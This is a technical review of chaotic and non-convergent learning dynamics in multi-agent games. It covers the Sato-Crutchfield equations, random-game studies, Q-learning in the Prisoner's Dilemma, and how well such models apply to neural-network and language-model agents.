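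Both papers conclude that "chaos is common", because the largest exponent was positive over a significant fraction of the values tried. The evidence for this is weak. Each paper varied only one of six parameters (two tie rewards, two memory loss rates and two adaptation rates). The 2005 scan covered α_X from 0.01 to 0.03, which leaves out the range where the equilibrium is stable. In the simulations with forgetting, chaos appeared only when the tie rewards had a positive sum. Rock-paper-scissors, in which every action loses to another, is also unusually likely to produce chaos. Tests on random games give a better idea of how often it occurs.

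### Three agents

Sato and colleagues simulated a three-agent version of matching pennies in which X and Y win if the number of heads is even, and Z wins if it is odd. In one case, only Z forgets, at a rate of 0.01. Play alternated between a contest of X against Z and one of Y against Z before settling at one of infinitely many possible points. At each of these points, Z and either X or Y choose heads and tails with equal probability, while the remaining agent can choose heads with any probability.

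In three-agent rock-paper-scissors, an agent that beats both others earns 2 and each of them loses 1. If two agents beat the third, they earn 1 each and the third loses 2. All other outcomes are ties. With memory loss rates of 0.01 and tie rewards of 0.5, −0.365 and 0.8, play followed a complicated limit cycle. With tie rewards of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6, play was chaotic and had two positive Lyapunov exponents, 0.0452 and 0.0065. This means small errors grew in two independent directions, whereas the two-agent simulations showed only one such direction.

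The equilibrium is nevertheless stable in both of these runs. Near equal probabilities, the tie rewards have no first-order effect on learning, and any amount of forgetting pulls play toward the equilibrium. Agents with the same settings can therefore reach the equilibrium if they start near it but end up in chaos if they start farther away. With two agents, by contrast, the sum of the tie rewards directly affects whether the equilibrium is stable.

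### Payoffs, forecasting and rationality

Chaos does not lower either agent's average reward in the zero-sum game. As in the proof that E is constant, X's relative entropy from the equilibrium grows at the rate at which X earns more than equilibrium play would. Equilibrium play earns ε_X/3 here against any opponent. Because this relative entropy stays between zero and E, X's rewards above and below ε_X/3 must balance over time. In the runs at ε_X = 0.5, X averages about 0.17 per interaction and Y about −0.17, whether the motion is regular or chaotic. Sato and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that rewards vary more around this average than they do at the equilibrium, so a risk-averse agent would prefer the equilibrium.

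They also used chaos to argue about what rational players would do. If an opponent's choice distribution follows a regular path, even an agent that extrapolates crudely can anticipate it and earn more. On this view, regular motion suggests that the learning rule is too simple to represent a person, who would notice the pattern. Chaotic motion is much harder to extrapolate, so it could persist between intelligent players. Sato and colleagues conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either converge to a Nash equilibrium or behave chaotically, because a player can't improve in either case. As informal evidence that people don't simply play the equilibrium, they cited the website of the World Rock-Paper-Scissors Society, whose members try to outguess their opponents.

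The conjecture has no proof, and the agents in the simulations don't extrapolate at all. Chaos also doesn't guarantee safety, because it only makes long forecasts unreliable and a player needs only short ones. At an exponent of 0.0415, an error takes about 17 time units to double, which is longer than a small circuit around the equilibrium. The equations assume that choice distributions barely change over many interactions, so an opponent could count X's recent actions and play the best reply. This would work about as well against chaotic motion as against regular motion.

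If X has perfect memory, however, the opponent cannot gain much in either case. The relation between X's relative entropy and its rewards comes from X's own equation, so it holds however the opponent behaves. Relative entropy cannot fall below zero, so X's total shortfall can never exceed its initial relative entropy. In the 2005 zero-sum runs, that initial value is at most 0.744, less than what X would lose if it lost every interaction for one time unit. A clever opponent could take that much once, and its average advantage would then shrink toward zero. The argument about exploitation applies better to agents that forget. Forgetting also reduces X's relative entropy from the equilibrium without earning X anything, which makes room for further losses.

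## Tests in larger games and with running learning algorithms

Chaos had appeared with only two agents and three actions, so Sato and Crutchfield expected larger systems to be even harder to forecast. They wrote that in large and varied groups "intrinsic unpredictability will become a dominant collective behavior", and the 2005 paper repeats this almost word for word. This prediction was an extrapolation, since neither paper simulated more than three agents.

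Both papers also listed extensions that applications would need. The equations leave out chance, so one extension was a version with finite histories and a finite, changing number of agents. Sato and colleagues also listed agents that adapt at different times, agents that choose from a continuous range, such as positions in space, and agents connected in networks. Networks would keep the model manageable. With ten agents and ten actions, each agent's payoff table has ten billion entries, but if agents interact only with their neighbors, a small table for each pair is enough.

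In the June talk *Multiagent Dynamical Systems*, Crutchfield (2005) described agents that share a set of tasks, each with a rate at which the group should service it. An agent earns a reward for servicing a neglected task, while the others lose in proportion to their neglect. Servicing a task too often is also penalized. Crutchfield's example was a wetland where ducks visit ponds with different nutrients. According to the abstract, he and three colleagues had worked out which reward schemes make such a group perform best, but the slides contain only the rules.

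### Random games with fifty actions

Galla and Farmer (2011) studied how common chaos is beyond rock-paper-scissors in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. They generated two-player games with 50 actions per player, drawing the payoffs at random from a bell curve and holding them fixed while the agents learned. Describing the state of such a game takes 98 numbers. Their agents update the memory of every action by its average reward, so the missing factor does not arise, and for small learning steps the agents follow the coupled replicator equations.

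Two quantities largely determine what happens. The first is the payoff correlation Γ (gamma), which compares what the two agents receive from the same pair of actions. It is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 if the payoffs are unrelated and 1 if both agents always receive the same reward. Galla and Farmer concentrated on values from −1 to 0. The second is the ratio α/β. Dividing the equation for xᵢ by β gives

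(1/β) × (rate of change of xᵢ) / xᵢ = (Rᵢ − R) + (α/β)(Hᵢ − H)

If both agents have the same α and β, only the ratio α/β matters, apart from the overall speed. When the ratio is large, forgetting keeps each agent's choice probabilities close to equal.

Play converged when Γ was near −1 and the ratio was large. When Γ was near 0 and the ratio was small, it usually ended in a limit cycle or chaos. In the most irregular example, the probability of an action could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise until the agent chose it often. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled at a fixed point.

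Many of the chaotic attractors had a high dimension. An attractor's dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a state on it, so a limit cycle has dimension 1. An observer who doesn't know a system's equations can often forecast it by finding a past state that resembles the present one and looking at what happened next, but this requires far more data when the dimension is high. If every coordinate must match to within a tenth of its range, finding a good match takes about 100 past observations in two dimensions and about 10²⁰ in twenty. Galla and Farmer found the highest dimensions at Γ ≈ −0.6 with very slow forgetting, and wrote that they did not understand why. They had less evidence there, because they discarded runs whose estimated dimension had not settled after a million steps, and few runs with very high dimensions settled.

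Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are unlearnable, meaning that any learning algorithm would end in high-dimensional chaos, but they tested only one family of learning rules. Their argument is also about forecasting from past patterns, and an opponent that responds to recent play doesn't need such forecasts.

Chaotic play still had some statistical regularities. The agents' combined payoff changed in bursts separated by calm periods, as prices do in financial markets, and large changes were more common than they would be under a bell curve. Even without being able to forecast the next burst, one may be able to estimate how often bursts of a given size occur.

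Economists have fitted a more general version of this learning rule to experiments with people. Pooled estimates give α/β ≈ 0.03, with wide variation between games. Galla and Farmer suggest that human learning may therefore be in or near the chaotic region. But the experiments used games with few actions, and the ratio depends on the units used to measure payoffs.

### More than two players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this work to any number of players p. They call the equations the "Sato-Crutchfield dynamics". For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of actions, they calculated that play converges to a unique fixed point only if

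α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. The region of convergence therefore shrinks as players are added. In simulations it shrank too, although computer memory limited these to 12 actions with three players and 4 actions with five. With five players, the calculated boundary exaggerated the size of the unstable region.

How strongly this result supports the 2003 forecast depends on how the payoffs are scaled. Sanders and colleagues increased the payoffs as they added players, so that the difference between a good action and a bad one stayed about the same when the others mixed many actions. In a game with ten actions each, their scaling makes a typical payoff about 3 with two players, 10 with three and 32 with four. If payoffs stayed the same size, gains and losses would average out over the growing number of combinations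 of the others' actions, and agents would have weaker reasons to prefer any action. For typical payoffs of 1, the same formula gives thresholds of roughly 0.52, 0.23 and 0.09 for two, three and four players, so the region of convergence grows. Adding players therefore makes learning less stable in these games only if the payoffs increase quickly enough.

Competition matters as well. With positively correlated payoffs, slow forgetting led to one of several stable outcomes instead of chaos.

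In two-player zero-sum games, any forgetting by both agents is enough for convergence, but Sanders and colleagues found chaos in zero-sum games with three or more players even when the agents forgot. This is possible because any game between two agents, X and Y, can be made zero-sum by adding a bystander Z, whose actions affect nobody and whose reward is minus the total of the other two. X and Y learn exactly as before, so if their learning was chaotic despite forgetting, as in some versions of rock-paper-scissors, it still is. With three agents, the zero-sum condition may therefore place no restriction on how any two of them affect each other.

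The bystander example also disproves a claim by Sato and colleagues in the 2005 paper that with perfect memory, the distance E, summed over all agents, is constant in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, however many agents there are. Suppose Z has two actions that always earn the same reward. Z's choice distribution then never changes, so its part of E stays constant. X and Y's part changes if their tie rewards don't cancel, so the total changes too. The claim is true if all rewards come from separate zero-sum games between pairs of agents, as in the networks for which Leonardos and colleagues proved convergence.

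A third competitor can prevent convergence without being a bystander. In Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, players choose positions along a line and divide the resource at each point according to how close they are. Their combined payoff is constant. In the main version, a player's influence falls off with distance along a bell curve, whose width is the player's reach. N identical players who each move toward higher payoffs can all settle at the average position of the resource if their reach exceeds

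√((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × (standard deviation of the resource)

For two players, the threshold is zero, so the shared position is always locally stable. For three players, it is about 0.71 standard deviations. When the resource has two peaks, three players spread out once their reach falls below the threshold. At a shorter reach they can chase one another in a cycle, and at an even shorter reach two of them share one peak while the third takes the other. Independent Q-learning agents with limited information went through the same sequence.

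Lovett and Fu also simulated 1,000 players on a map of job postings, and the players settled into clusters. A large group can therefore be orderly, but these players were identical, and Sato and Crutchfield's forecast was about varied groups.

### From random payoffs to designed games

Random games show what is typical when payoffs have no structure beyond a correlation. To find the cause of instability, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues examined games with two actions per player in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017). Agents that learned quickly failed to converge when the game had a cycle of best responses, as matching pennies does. Their behavior could even be chaotic because they learned in steps of finite size. Chaos is impossible in the continuous equations for two agents with two actions each.

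Only 2 of the 16 possible payoff orderings contain such a cycle, so if all the payoffs are independent, about one in eight random games has one. Negative correlation makes cycles more common. The Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

Galla and Farmer argue that one can estimate how any game will behave from its correlation and learning parameters, because its payoff matrix is a possible draw from their random games. But a possible draw can be extremely untypical of those games. With 50 actions and independent payoffs, the chance that a given player has one action that is best against everything the other might do is about 1 in 10⁸³. A designer can create such a game by adding a large bonus to one action. Studies of random games are a useful baseline for complicated competition that nobody designed, but a designer should look for cycles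 of best responses in the actual game.

### Independent Q-learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of these results come from averaged equations or simulations of averaged learning. Random variation in the opponent's actions may not change much by itself. Galla and Farmer also tried learners that respond to individual random actions, and Sanders and colleagues describe the differences as not dramatic. Which memories an agent updates matters more.

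Goll and colleagues ran independent Q-learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, an agent updates only the value of the action it took:

new Q = Q + 0.01 × (reward + 0.8 × largest Q − Q)

Here 0.01 is the learning rate and 0.8 is the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. The temperature was 1. According to the replicator-type model of this algorithm, both agents should settle at about 23 percent cooperation within a few hundred steps.

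The actual runs were very different. When the agents began with cooperation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, play stayed nearly constant until about step 70,000 and then oscillated indefinitely. When they began at 0.9 and 0.7, they cooperated almost all the time for about two million steps, then cooperation collapsed and the same oscillations followed. A researcher who stopped the second run after one million steps would have concluded that the agents had learned to cooperate.

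The discount factor explains much of the difference. At a resting point it raises the values of both actions equally, which doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the replicator-type model omits it. But the values take time to rise to that level, and the value of a rarely used action rises slowly. In the first run, the second agent soon defected almost every time. Its values were rising toward about 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection, at which it would cooperate about 22 percent of the time. Because it almost never cooperated, however, the value of cooperation lagged far behind.

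When the value caught up, the second agent began to cooperate, which raised the first agent's rewards. The first agent was defecting more often than cooperating, so its value for defection rose faster and it nearly stopped cooperating. This lowered the second agent's rewards and made it cooperate even more. Then the agents switched roles and the process repeated.

With a discount factor of 0, the runs took a different path from the model's but ended near its resting point. Goll and colleagues calculated that at this temperature, the resting point becomes unstable at a discount factor of about 0.75.

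The experiment tests the equations as a model of Q-learning. It does not directly test Sato and Crutchfield's own rule, which has no discount factor and a different forgetting step. A direct test would run the 2005 rule step by step and compare the result with the equations.

### Neural networks, partner choice and language models

In larger systems, a neural network replaces the table of values. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi trained independent Q-learners of this kind, with eight runs per game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents mostly settled near mutual defection. Three agents that had to spread out over a set of landmarks also reached fairly stable behavior.

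In matching pennies, the agents kept cycling, although the equations with forgetting imply convergence in this zero-sum game. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute departures from the replicator equation to the extra randomness that neural networks and their training introduce. They estimated a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.039 and a dimension of 1.15, close to the value of 1 for a limit cycle. The positive exponent is weak evidence of chaos, because they estimated it from how quickly similar stretches of a noisy run drift apart, which noise alone can cause. Raising the discount factor toward 1 suppressed the cycling, whereas in Goll and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma a higher discount factor caused oscillations.

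Some game-playing systems use a term much like memory loss to stop play from cycling. DeepNash, DeepMind's system for the board game Stratego, penalizes an agent for departing from a reference set of choice probabilities. If the reference gives every action equal probability, the penalty has the same form as the forgetting term in the coupled replicator equations, with strength α/β. In a two-agent zero-sum game, the penalty draws play toward a single resting point. DeepNash's training method then makes that point the new reference and repeats the process, moving play toward a Nash equilibrium. The reference for Sato and Crutchfield's agents stays fixed at equal probabilities, so they settle at a compromise between those probabilities and good play.

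Changing who meets whom can also change the outcome. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* studies a large population that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and learns by policy gradient, a method that adjusts choice probabilities directly in the direction of higher reward. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. If partners always stay together or always separate, the average dynamics lead to universal defection. Suppose instead that two agents stay together only if both cooperated, and otherwise the learning agent draws a new partner at random. With two rounds per episode, cooperation increases if

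b × (variance of cooperation probabilities in the population) > 2c

The variance matters because an agent gains from keeping a cooperative partner only if some partners are more cooperative than others. In a population where half the agents always cooperate and half never do, the variance is 0.25, its largest possible value, so b must be more than 8 times c. With longer episodes, b can be smaller relative to c, but the population still does not reach full cooperation.

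Agents built on language models break several assumptions of the coupled replicator equations. In the equations, an agent changes slowly and only through the rewards it remembers. A language model can change its behavior after a single message from another agent, while its trained parameters stay the same. It may also read a description of the game and reason about the other players. Its possible actions are texts rather than a short fixed list. The averaging step assumes that agents choose independently, but agents that read the same conversation may make correlated choices because they respond to the same messages.

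The equations are more plausible as a rough model of training if several language models learn by reinforcement from their interactions and each update is small. Even then, the details of the algorithm matter. In the partner-choice model, for example, an agent that cooperates 1 percent of the time changes about 100 times more slowly under policy gradient than under a replicator equation with the same rewards and constant.
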